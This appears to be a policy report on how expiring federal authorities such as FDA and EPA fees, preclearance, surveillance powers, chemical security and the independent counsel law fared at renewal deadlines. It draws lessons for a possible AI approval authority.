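Reviews have become much faster. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that the FDA took more than 29 months on average in 1992, whereas the median approval now takes 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. The Chamber credits the fees for this, although approval times had already begun to fall before 1992. The two medians match the time limits in the agreement, as one would expect if reviewers usually finish just before the deadline.

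Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline once the fee law took effect. Drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the company for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The withdrawal estimate was very imprecise because withdrawals are rare, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 27.8.

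FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study's data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the result. The researchers corrected their data but stood by the main conclusion. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and a different group of colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more withdrawals and safety warnings.

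A separate team, Downing and colleagues, found a similar result with newer drugs. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Safety problems emerged after approval for 71 of them, and were about 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved close to a deadline. Only three of the 222 left the market for safety reasons, so most of these problems led to new warnings.

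The link therefore seems real, but it does not prove that hurried reviewers caused the problems. A drug with ambiguous trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline and may also be more dangerous. Nobody assigns review deadlines at random, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

The benefits of faster reviews may outweigh any harm from deadlines. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access to drugs under the fee law saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn at 56,000 years, as an extreme upper limit. Frank and colleagues (2014) found that about 27 per 100 drugs approved after 1992 received a black-box warning or left the market within 16 years, compared with 21 per 100 approved earlier. Better detection could explain part of that increase.

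These studies concern the deadline for each application, not the five-year expiry of the fees. The two are connected because industry negotiates review times whenever the fees come up for renewal. An AI approval authority that depended on temporary fees would have to negotiate in the same way with a few large developers, who would probably ask for reviews that take only weeks.

### What Congress has added to the fee renewals

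Because the FDA needs each renewal bill and drug makers want it, legislators often attach other changes to the law on medicines.

| Year | When the renewal became law | Main changes beyond the fee agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | About seven weeks after the fees expired | Allowed some approvals on one main trial plus supporting evidence; relaxed limits on promoting unapproved uses |
| 2002 | More than three months early | Passed as part of a law on bioterrorism |
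| 2007 | Three days early | New safety powers for the FDA |
| 2012 | Nearly three months early | Created a faster route for drugs that look like major advances; required more reporting of shortages |
| 2017 | Six weeks early | Required studies in children for some cancer drugs |
| 2022 | On the last day | Very few |

The fees lapsed in 1997, but Congress made the new law retroactive to October 1, the day after they expired, so the gap did little damage. Congress has passed every renewal since then in time, though sometimes only just. In 2017 Senator Lamar Alexander warned that the FDA would have to start sending layoff notices to more than 5,000 employees if Congress did not act that summer.

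The 2007 renewal is the best evidence that such a deadline can strengthen a regulator. In 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx, a widely used painkiller, because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The FDA had spent more than a year negotiating with Merck over a warning on the label because it could not order one. Senators Edward Kennedy and Michael Enzi introduced a drug safety bill in 2006, but it did not pass.

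Their proposals became law a year later through the fee renewal. The FDA gained the power to order new safety studies of drugs already on sale, require changes to their labels, restrict how companies distribute risky drugs, and fine companies that do not comply. The law also expanded the use of fees for monitoring drugs after approval. The House passed the final bill 405 to 7.

Drug makers still won some arguments. The Senate removed a proposed power to ban consumer advertising for certain new drugs during their first two years on the market. The deadline helped the reformers by giving them a bill that companies needed Congress to pass, but the scandal over Vioxx and the Democratic victory in the 2006 elections also helped.

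That advantage disappeared in 2022. The House voted 392 to 28 for a renewal that would also have tightened the rules for accelerated approval, which lets a drug go on sale on preliminary evidence of benefit. Senator Richard Burr, the leading Republican on the Senate health committee, wanted a renewal without such additions. Congress eventually renewed the fees in a stopgap spending law and added almost nothing to the renewal. Opponents of the reforms did not have to risk the fees, just as opponents of the Texas fundraising limits had not had to risk the Railroad Commission.

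Unlike the fundraising limits, the accelerated approval reforms became law anyway that December, in a large spending bill. By then the reformers evidently had enough support to pass them without the fee deadline.

### The talks for 2027

BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) reported that the Trump administration had set aside its long-standing unease about user fees and opened the talks smoothly. The administration wanted companies to run more early trials in the United States, and the FDA had proposed a $10 million penalty for a company that first tested a drug on people overseas. By April, BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported that the industry appeared to have replaced the penalty with a $2 million fee cut for companies that ran their early trials in the United States.

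That change shows how much an industry can obtain before legislators see an agreement. But it concerned where companies run trials, so it is little evidence that companies also weakened safety standards.

Negotiators finished in May, and the FDA published the proposed agreement in August. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) says it would cover fiscal years 2028 through 2032 and give the FDA discretion to extend a review deadline once. If reviewers use the extension for difficult applications, it could ease the pressure that Carpenter and colleagues worried about. The agreement would also add two meetings about factories, one before a company applies and one after an inspection, because manufacturing faults often delay drugs with otherwise strong evidence.

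The FDA must send its final recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027. By then Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will control Congress, but President Trump will still have to sign the bill. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that a senior official did not expect the election to affect the renewal. That is probably right about the fees themselves, but it is harder to predict whether legislators will attach other changes. BioCentury expected some brinkmanship over a bill that has to pass.

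### Chemicals: a short extension and no reform

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the EPA before it makes a new industrial chemical. Until 2016, the chemical could go on the market after 90 days if the agency had not acted. Freedhoff (2026), in *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff, Ph.D*, told senators that the EPA formally assessed the risks of only about 20 percent of new chemicals in those years. Freedhoff helped negotiate the 2016 reform as a congressional aide and later ran the EPA's chemicals office.

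Since the reform, the EPA has had to decide on every new chemical, and the company must wait even if the agency misses its 90-day deadline. Those duties are permanent, but the same reform let the EPA charge companies for up to 25 percent of certain costs only until September 30, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) explains that if the fee authority lapsed, the agency would depend on appropriations alone, as it did before 2018.

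The authority did not lapse in September. On September 2 President Trump signed a stopgap spending law that extended it by 72 days, to December 11, without amending it (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). Both chambers had held hearings on broader bills earlier in the year, but Congress put off the amendments as the midterm elections approached.

Industry had been preparing for the deadline for at least a year. The American Alliance for Innovation (2025), a coalition of trade associations, wrote to committee leaders that the renewal was "a ripe opportunity to improve TSCA". White (2026), testifying for the American Chemistry Council, said that more than 90 percent of active reviews had passed the 90-day limit and over 60 percent of cases had been pending for more than a year. The council supported the fees but wanted Congress to pair them with performance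 measures and keep reviewers focused on a chemical's intended and likely uses.

Republican committee leaders took up many of these ideas. The House draft covered much of the statute, while the Senate draft focused on new chemicals, according to *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Wiley. Both would have renewed the fees for about ten years.

Freedhoff thought some of the Senate draft would help, such as standard methods for reviewing similar chemicals, but identified several provisions that could weaken the system:

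- The EPA can now restrict a new chemical if it "may present" an unreasonable risk. Under the draft it would have to find such a risk "more likely than not", which is difficult when a company has supplied little data.
- Some chemicals could skip review because they were equivalent to ones already on the market. Many of those older chemicals never had a safety review themselves.
- The draft did not make clear whether a company could start selling if the EPA ran out of time. If it could, the pre-2016 system would partly return.

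Karyn Schmidt, a lawyer with long experience in trade associations, took the opposite view of the equivalence rule in the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026). She called it "particularly elegant" because the EPA would treat a chemical the same way whatever it was made from.

Environmental and health groups wanted Congress to renew the fees and leave the rest of the law alone. More than 250 of them signed a letter against reopening it, and The New Lede's *Hundreds of groups urge Congress not to weaken chemical safety law* (2026) quotes one signatory as saying that Congress could renew the fees separately. Labour unions asked for more transparent reviews. Toxic-Free Future's *Protect our health. Protect TSCA* records that more than 250 organizations wrote to Senate leaders again in July. These groups organized even though industry has the advantage in Olson's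 theory, perhaps because many already existed and had fought over the 2016 reform.

So far they have come closer than industry to getting what they wanted. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought a longer fee renewal possible before the new Congress takes office but larger changes unlikely. Another short extension may come first. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that legislators were discussing a stopgap until February or March. The fee authority would continue only if the stopgap included it.

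#### Why the deadline had so little force

The fees bring in much less than the 25 percent limit suggests. In most years from 2019 through 2024, the EPA collected between $2.7 million and $5.5 million, while appropriated funding for the chemicals program was $82.8 million in 2024. At that rate, losing a month of fees would cost the agency less than half a million dollars on average. Fees matter more to the review of new chemicals, where Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026) puts their share at roughly a quarter.

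The EPA collects much more in fees when it begins evaluating chemicals already on the market, because the makers of each chemical together owe $4.29 million. In 2021 the agency collected $28.6 million. It expected $26.2 million in 2026, including about $21 million from five evaluations. But it can charge only after publishing an evaluation's final scope, and it fell behind. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* reported that the EPA had therefore lost the chance to collect from the makers of five chemicals before the September deadline. The delay cost the program far more than a short lapse would have.

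Since a lapse would have done only modest harm at first, neither side had to concede much to avoid one. Industry could wait for a better bill, and environmental groups could refuse changes without putting the whole review program at risk. Drug makers and the FDA cannot wait as easily.

The renewal also needed support from both parties in the Senate. Freedhoff recalled that one senator's objections once delayed a similar renewal of pesticide fees for about a year. She did not name the senator, but the description fits Tom Udall of New Mexico, who delayed a renewal in 2018 to protect safety rules for farmworkers. The version that passed in 2019 barred the EPA from weakening most of those rules for more than two years, so a legislator with the power to block a renewal can also use the deadline to seek stricter regulation.

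### Voting rules: the duty itself expires

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before making any change to their voting rules, a process called preclearance. Congress imposed this requirement because these places had used literacy tests and similar devices to keep Black citizens from voting, and officials often adopted a new device when courts struck one down. Approval could come from either the US attorney general or a federal court in Washington. If the attorney general did not object within 60 days, the change could take effect.

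Under the coverage formula, places needed approval if officials there had used a test in November 1964 and fewer than half of the adults had registered or voted in that year's presidential election. The act's general ban on racial discrimination in voting was nationwide and had no end date, but preclearance was temporary. Covered places could ask a court to release them after five years without a discriminatory test, and since the act itself suspended the tests, most could have left in 1970.

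If the approval requirement had lapsed, officials could have changed an election rule at once, and voters would have had to challenge it through ordinary lawsuits and prove discrimination, perhaps after an election had already taken place. The officials subject to approval, unlike drug makers, would therefore have gained from a lapse.

By the reasoning in the earlier numerical example, that should have weakened oversight at each renewal, and in 1970 it nearly did. The Nixon administration wanted to replace preclearance, and the House passed the administration's bill by 208 votes to 203. The Senate restored the requirement, and Congress extended it for five years and added places where turnout had been low in 1968. In 1975 Congress extended preclearance for seven more years and brought in Texas, Arizona and Alaska by covering places that had held elections only in English despite having many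 voters who spoke another language.

The 1982 renewal extended preclearance for 25 years and made it easier for places with good records to leave the system. Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina tried to block it with a filibuster, but the Senate voted by a large majority to end debate. By then Black voters had become an important part of the electorate in the covered states, and many Southern legislators did not want to vote against them. Preclearance had changed who could vote legislators out, which helped it survive the renewal.

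Congress renewed the system again in 2006, a year before it was due to expire, by votes of 98 to 0 in the Senate and 390 to 33 in the House. It also overturned two Supreme Court decisions that had narrowed the grounds for refusing a change, but it kept the coverage formula, which used data from 1964, 1968 and 1972. The House rejected an amendment that would have based the formula on recent presidential elections.

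Updating the formula would have forced legislators to decide which places to add and which to release, and that might have ended their agreement on the bill. Congress left the formula unchanged. In 2009 the Supreme Court warned that it raised serious constitutional questions, and Congress did not respond. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) the court struck the formula down by five votes to four.

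Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that Congress could not single out states on the basis of such old data. In Mississippi, for example, 6.7 percent of Black adults were registered to vote in 1965, but by 2004 they were registered at a higher rate than white adults. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that the improvement showed the system was working. Between 1982 and 2006 the Justice Department had blocked more than 700 changes as discriminatory.

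The court left the preclearance requirement in the statute, but without a formula it applies only to places that a judge orders to seek approval. Texas announced the same day that it would enforce a voter identification law that a federal court had refused to approve. Congress could write a new formula, but the House and Senate have never agreed on one. Opponents of preclearance now only have to block a new law, whereas before 2013 they had to block a renewal.

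### Who needed each renewal and who gained

| System | What expires | What stays if nothing passes | Who would gain from a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The FDA's authority to collect fees | The duty to get approval | Almost nobody |
| Chemicals | The EPA's authority to collect fees | The duty to wait for the EPA's decision | Very few companies, though most would lose little at first |
| Voting rules before 2013 | The duty to get approval in covered places | The general ban on discrimination | Officials who wanted to change their rules without approval |

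Drug companies have gained the most from regular renewals, which give them predictable reviews and a say in how the FDA works. Patients have benefited from faster access to drugs and from the safety powers the FDA gained in 2007, although some have probably taken drugs that should have been reviewed for longer. A lapse would hurt drug makers, and in 2007 reformers used that risk to win the new safety powers. They could not do the same in 2022 because legislators separated the fees from the reforms.

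Voters in the covered states needed renewal far more than the officials did, and for four decades they got it. This is the clearest evidence that regulated parties do not always win at a deadline. Civil rights groups were well organized, the votes were public, and few politicians wanted to be blamed for ending the protection. An AI approval authority might have public support as strong as this after a serious accident, but it would be unwise to count on that support at every renewal.

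The voting case also shows that a regulator can be renewed at every deadline and still lose its power because nobody updated the rule defining whom it covers. AI laws often identify the models they cover by the amount of computing used to train them. Such a threshold could become a poor guide to which models are dangerous within a few years, long before a ten-year renewal came due.

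## What Congress has done when federal powers expired

Congress renewed preclearance four times in 41 years. It renewed section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, a surveillance power, nine times between 2005 and 2019, but seven of those renewals changed only the end date. More frequent deadlines evidently did not make legislators examine the power more closely. Congress has also missed deadlines, and it has never restored some of the powers that lapsed, including the authority for a program to protect chemical plants from terrorists.

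### Section 215: two reforms in nine renewals

Section 215 let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, to order a business to hand over records or other "tangible things" for a terrorism or spying investigation.

| Renewal | New end date | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | February 3, 2006 | None |
| February 2006 | March 10, 2006 | None |
| March 2006 | End of 2009 | Businesses could challenge orders in court; the FBI had to show that records were relevant; audits |
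| December 2009 | February 28, 2010 | None |
| February 2010 | February 28, 2011 | None |
| February 2011 | May 27, 2011 | None |
| May 2011 | June 1, 2015 | None |
| June 2015 | December 15, 2019 | Ended the bulk collection of phone records |
| November 2019 | March 15, 2020 | None |

Negotiators had agreed on most of the March 2006 changes before the first deadline, so the expiry date was partly responsible for them. Senators who wanted stronger privacy protections then held up the bill on December 16, 2005. That morning, the *New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was listening to some Americans' international calls without warrants. Congress passed two short extensions, and the senators won a few more concessions.

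One of the changes, which required the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records it wanted were relevant to an investigation, had an unexpected result. In May 2006 the court accepted the government's argument that almost all Americans' phone records were relevant to finding terrorists, because analysts could not know in advance which ones they would need. The court let the NSA collect the numbers, times and lengths of calls every day, though not what people said.

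Congress extended the power four times from 2009 to 2011 while the public did not know how the government was using it. The administration prepared a classified summary for legislators, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not share it with other members, so many newer ones probably voted without knowing either. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who did know, warned in that year's debate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out. An AI approval authority would hold developers' trade secrets and sensitive test results, so legislators reviewing it might be just as poorly informed.

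Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the phone-record program in June 2013. A federal privacy board later reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Even so, a bill to end the bulk collection fell two votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate in November 2014, more than six months before the deadline.

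In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorized the program. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, wanted to keep the program and proposed extending section 215 unchanged for two months, but senators rejected the proposal. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, who wanted the power to end, then used the Senate's rules to block a last-minute deal, and section 215 lapsed on June 1. The next day the Senate passed the reform by 67 votes to 32. Under it, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request those connected with a specific search term, such as a phone number.

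The leak made this reform possible, but the timing suggests that it passed because of the deadline. After the clean extension failed, senators who liked the old program had to choose between a weaker version and no program at all.

The power expired at the 2020 deadline. By then the NSA had shut down its phone-record program after repeated technical errors, and the Justice Department's inspector general had found serious mistakes in the FBI's applications to monitor a former adviser to the Trump campaign. The House passed a renewal bill in March, and the Senate passed a different version in May. President Trump then threatened a veto, House leaders cancelled a vote on the Senate's version, and Congress never passed a final bill.

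Since then the FBI has had to rely on the narrower pre-2001 law, which covers records held by transport companies, hotels, storage firms and vehicle rental companies. It can still use section 215 in investigations it opened before the lapse.

### Section 702: reforms at two deadlines

Unlike the phone-record program, which covered Americans' calls, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is aimed at foreigners abroad. Intelligence agencies choose the targets and require US communications companies to hand over the targets' messages. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the surveillance court approves the program's procedures for up to a year at a time but does not approve each target. Targets also write to Americans, so the agencies collect many Americans' messages too, and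 the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant.

Congress passed a six-month surveillance law in August 2007, let it expire in February 2008, and replaced it that July with section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress then renewed section 702 five times through April 2024. The renewals in 2012, December 2017 and December 2023 only moved the expiration date, while those in January 2018 and April 2024 also changed the law.

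Those changes often dealt with problems that the court had already found. Until 2017, for example, the NSA also collected messages that only mentioned a target. It stopped that year after the court objected to how analysts had searched for Americans' communications. Congress acted on the court's findings only when the power came up for renewal. The 2018 renewal restricted any return to the practice, and the 2024 renewal prohibited it.

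The FBI's searches for Americans' messages followed a similar course. According to Citizens for Renewing America's *FISA Fact Sheet 702*, a campaign document, the government told the court about more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, which the court described in an April 2022 opinion. By then, the FBI had begun to tighten its rules. By official counts, its searches for Americans fell from almost 3 million in the year to November 2021 to 119,383 the following year, although about 1.9 million of the earlier searches came from efforts to stop foreign hackers from attacking critical infrastructure.

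*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, reports that the number fell to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 renewal wrote into law internal approval procedures the FBI already had, so most of the decline came before Congress acted.

The coming deadline may still have caused some of that decline, because FBI officials needed legislators' votes and knew that the searches were the main complaint. This is better evidence than most that the prospect of renewal improves an agency's conduct, though the court was also pressing the FBI to change. The totals may be too low, because the FBI failed to track all of its searches, as Goitein (2026) pointed out in testimony for the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group that favours tighter limits on surveillance.

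Congress also expanded the surveillance in 2024. It allowed agencies to gather information on drug trafficking and to check foreign travellers against the database. It extended the duty to help to most service providers with access to communications equipment. Goitein said this covered a "dizzying range" of American businesses. An amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie.

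The Senate then passed the renewal shortly after the midnight deadline, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On*. The renewal lasted only two years, so the warrant question soon came up again.

The deadlines and shorter terms drew little public attention. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* suggests that Americans last discussed these powers widely after Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Congress had faced several renewal deadlines since then. Most of the attention came from committee members, intelligence officials and privacy groups, many of whom had been arguing about the same questions for years.

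### Surveillance continued after the June 2026 lapse

By early 2026, the critics could also cite a federal district court ruling, published in 2025, that the Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant to search section 702 data for information about an American. Congress still could not agree on a long-term renewal before the April 2026 deadline, so it postponed the deadline to June 12.

President Trump made agreement harder. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026), a sharply critical article, blamed the lapse on his attempt to tie the renewal to a voting bill he could not get through Congress. He also chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and political ally, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had supported section 702 for years refused to extend it unless he withdrew Pulte.

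On June 11 the House rejected a short clean extension by 218 votes to 198. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that seven Democrats voted for it and 19 Republicans against. The dispute resembled the one in Texas in 2017, when legislators used the medical board's renewal to bargain over other bills. But the Democrats' demand was more closely related to the expiring power, since Pulte would have overseen the agencies that use it.

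Section 702 expired the next day, but the collection did not stop. The 2008 law's transition rules keep existing orders in force until they expire, and the court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March. The agencies can therefore continue collecting until March 17, 2027, a date also given in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

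Some legislators feared that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits after June and so refuse to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) shows that the transition rules keep that protection for existing orders. After the 2007 law expired, the court decided that a company still had to obey an order issued before the lapse. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that people on all sides expected any new challenge to fail.

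The March date is a much more serious deadline. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. The government estimated that section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025. It could not seek that many individual orders, and many of the targets would not meet the probable cause standard.

Officials might look for a way around the lapse. In June, before the expiry, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap in surveillance. Such an order might support some collection overseas, but it probably could not compel American companies to help, as section 702 does.

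In November, intelligence leaders asked Congress to restore the law. The privacy groups' strongest argument is the long grace period, which lets the surveillance continue even if Congress waits until after the new members arrive in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that supporters hoped to add the renewal to the annual defense bill before January, because the incoming Democratic majority would probably want reforms. More than 25 civil society groups objected, and as of November 18 legislators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defense bill.

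### Chemical security: the industry wanted the program back

The program for high-risk chemical sites was closer to an approval authority than the surveillance powers were, because each site needed the government to approve its security plan. The Department of Homeland Security set up the program in 2007 to keep terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them near homes, and the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran it.

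GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 review by Congress's audit office, describes how the program worked. Companies had to tell the agency if they held at least a set amount of any of more than 300 chemicals. Officials used this information to identify the sites at greatest risk, about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities in 2023. Those sites had to meet 18 standards, including ones for fences, computer security and background checks. Inspectors visited about every two years and could order a company to correct problems.

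The program was due to expire in late July 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, and supporters in the Senate tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a lengthy debate but fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul objected, complaining that Congress had not properly examined whether the program duplicated other rules. The Senate's leaders could have held an ordinary vote, but that might have taken days just before the August recess. They did not hold one, and the program lapsed on July 28.

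Paul's opposition was decisive, but he was not acting for the companies, whose main trade associations had asked Congress to renew the program. The companies had already paid for fences, cameras and security staff, but only the government could check workers against its terrorist watchlist. GAO interviewed six companies and three associations, and all of them named the loss of those checks as the most serious problem since the lapse. GAO chose the companies partly because they were willing to meet its staff, so their views may not represent the whole industry.

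The fallback left voluntary advice in place of enforceable rules.

| Activity | Before the lapse | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of dangerous chemicals | Required | CISA cannot require them |
| Security plans | Required at about 3,200 high-risk sites | Each company decides |
| Federal inspections | About 160 a month | None under the program |
| New names checked for terrorist ties | About 9,000 a month | None under the program |

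The inspection figure comes from Quartz's *The US government is eager to restore powers*, which reported on the lapse that summer, and the number of names comes from Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress*. In an official notice, CISA encouraged companies to keep their security measures in place and said it would contact them if Congress restored the program. An article in HSToday estimated that within the first few months, about 41,000 people had gained access to dangerous chemicals without the check, and that inspectors would have found hundreds of security gaps in that time.

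Kelly Murray, who ran the program, told Congress that the checks missed over four months would probably have identified someone with suspected terrorist ties. This is plausible, because official totals show that the government had checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or roughly one in 38,000. At that rate, four months of checks on about 36,000 new names would have found about one match on average.

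At the same rates, CISA would have checked about 360,000 more people between the lapse and this month and found nine or ten matches. A match does not mean the person planned an attack, and companies may have screened some workers through other federal programs. CISA told GAO that it had not assessed how the lapse affected security. It also no longer kept its old inspection data in a form that GAO could readily examine, so it may now be hard to tell how much the program achieved.

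For more than a year after the lapse, CISA kept most of its chemical security staff. In September 2024 it had 214 people, filling 96 percent of the available posts. A year later it had 52. The lapse did not cause the whole decline, because the Trump administration was cutting staff across the government. But Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a specialist blog, quotes a budget document that gives the end of the program as one reason for cutting $40 million and 178 posts.

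This makes a late renewal much less useful than a prompt one. Congress could restore the legal powers in a day, but CISA would have to hire and train inspectors again, identify the high-risk sites and review new security plans. Companies told GAO that they had lost officials who knew their sites well, and that they no longer knew whom to contact.

GAO recommended that CISA arrange voluntary watchlist checks, a service that had cost only about $500,000 a year. The Department of Homeland Security refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems. More than three years after the lapse, the program remains closed, and CISA has scaled back most of the voluntary site assessments that were supposed to partly replace it.

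### Cyber information sharing: repeated short extensions

Paul later held up renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which companies wanted even more openly. The law protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share information about hacking attempts with one another or the government, but it does not require them to share anything. If it lapses, companies can still report an attack, but their lawyers have more reason to tell them to wait or leave out details.

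The law expired on September 30, 2025, as a government shutdown began. Congress revived it in November in the spending law that ended the shutdown, but only until January 30, 2026. A later law extended it to the end of September, and the stopgap law that prolonged the EPA's chemical fees then extended it to December 11, when it will lapse again unless Congress acts. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counted two lapses by late November.

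Like the companies, the White House has called for a longer renewal (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). In November, 35 industry groups asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). They wanted the extension included in the defense bill, which supporters of section 702 also hoped to use (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

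Paul chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that he would not accept a long-term renewal without a provision on speech. He has accused CISA of pressuring social media companies to remove posts. Democrats will take over his committee in January, which should make a longer renewal easier, although he can still object on the Senate floor.

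The damage from the lapses is harder to measure than in the chemical case. Industry groups and officials warned that companies would share less, but these were predictions, and the groups wanted a renewal. Repeated short extensions cause problems even when Congress passes them in time, because a company planning a data-sharing system cannot tell whether its legal protection will last three months or ten years.

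In both cases, as with the Texas Medical Board, a legislator with his own aims had the leverage. Companies wanted both laws, but one senator's objections were enough to end the first and keep the second on short extensions.

The cyber law survived because legislators could add it to spending bills that had to pass, but they never added the chemical program to one after it lapsed. An extension may be easier to add while companies still have the benefit and can complain about losing it. Restoring the chemical program would mean reimposing duties on thousands of sites, including some whose owners may have grown used to operating without inspections.

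### Expired authorizations that Congress keeps funding

Congress kept paying most of the chemical security staff for a year after it let their legal powers expire. Other federal programs usually continue when only their funding authorization has expired.

The Congressional Budget Office found that Congress provided $516 billion for fiscal year 2024 to programs whose authorizations had expired, more than a quarter of what it appropriates each year for discretionary programs. The office counted more than 1,200 expired authorizations, although many were for programs that no longer received money. The largest sum, about $119 billion, was for veterans' health care, whose authorization expired in 1998 even though Congress clearly still wanted to provide that care.

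This kind of expiry has little effect because an appropriation gives an agency legal authority to spend. GAO has long held that an agency may continue a program whose authorization has expired if Congress funds the program and no other law forbids continuing it.

Legislators who want a program to continue therefore don't need to reauthorize it. They may prefer not to, because a bill would invite amendments and take time from other work. Opponents gain nothing by blocking the bill, because missing the deadline doesn't end the program and brings very little scrutiny.

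An expired authorization can give critics a reason to attack a program. In November 2024 Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy, whom Trump had chosen to lead a campaign against government waste, announced that they would target more than $500 billion of spending that Congress had not authorized. But the lack of authorization was poor evidence of waste, since the spending included veterans' care and other programs with broad support. Congress mostly missed reauthorization deadlines because of committees' workloads or disagreements.

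Congress can keep up regular reviews without much threat of a lapse. It has passed a defense authorization bill every year for more than six decades, although most military spending could continue under the appropriations laws alone. The armed services committees have made the bill their main work, and other members support it partly because they can add their own proposals. An AI approval authority might get regular attention if one committee treated its review as an important yearly task, but Congress rarely gives a civilian regulator that much time.

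### The independent counsel law: a sunset that ended a power

After Watergate, the independent counsel law of 1978 created a way to investigate presidents and their senior officials. President Nixon had forced the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him, so Congress wanted prosecutors whom a president could not easily remove. If the attorney general found reasonable grounds for further investigation, three judges would choose a prosecutor from outside the Justice Department. Congress set the law to expire after five years.

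Congress used the deadlines to revise the independent counsel law. The first renewal raised the threshold for an investigation and gave the attorney general more discretion. In 1987, during the investigation of the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, Congress took back some of that discretion. The Supreme Court upheld the law the following year, with only Justice Antonin Scalia dissenting.

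Republicans had come to see the Iran investigation as long, expensive and partisan, and they blocked the next renewal. The law lapsed in December 1992. Congress revived it in June 1994 with tighter controls on spending, and President Clinton signed it. That August the judges appointed Kenneth Starr to investigate Clinton's property dealings. Starr went on to examine Clinton's relationship with Monica Lewinsky, and the House impeached the president in December 1998.

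Both parties had now seen their own officials investigated under the law. At Senate hearings in 1999, Attorney General Janet Reno opposed renewal, and so did Starr himself. The American Bar Association, which had supported the law since the 1970s, also came to oppose it. A few senators proposed a narrower replacement, but it made no progress, and the law expired on June 30, 1999.

This is the outcome supporters of sunset clauses hope for. Legislators had 20 years of cases to judge and had tried to fix the law at three renewals, and they let it expire when most of them no longer believed in it. Without an expiry date, they would have had to pass a repeal, and many might have been reluctant to vote for less independent investigation of presidents just after an impeachment.

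The expiry was also easier to accept because officials could still be investigated. Cases already under way continued, and the investigation of a former housing secretary lasted until 2006. In 1999 the Justice Department issued regulations that let the attorney general appoint a special counsel from outside the government, and Robert Mueller investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election under them. An attorney general can change these regulations without asking Congress.

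## Expiry dates in AI laws and bills

Federal testing of new AI models also depends on executive decisions that a president can change without Congress. No federal law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, so as of December 2026 the United States has no AI approval authority. It has a voluntary testing program, and in June the government used export controls to restrict two models that a developer had already released.

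### A voluntary program and an export ban

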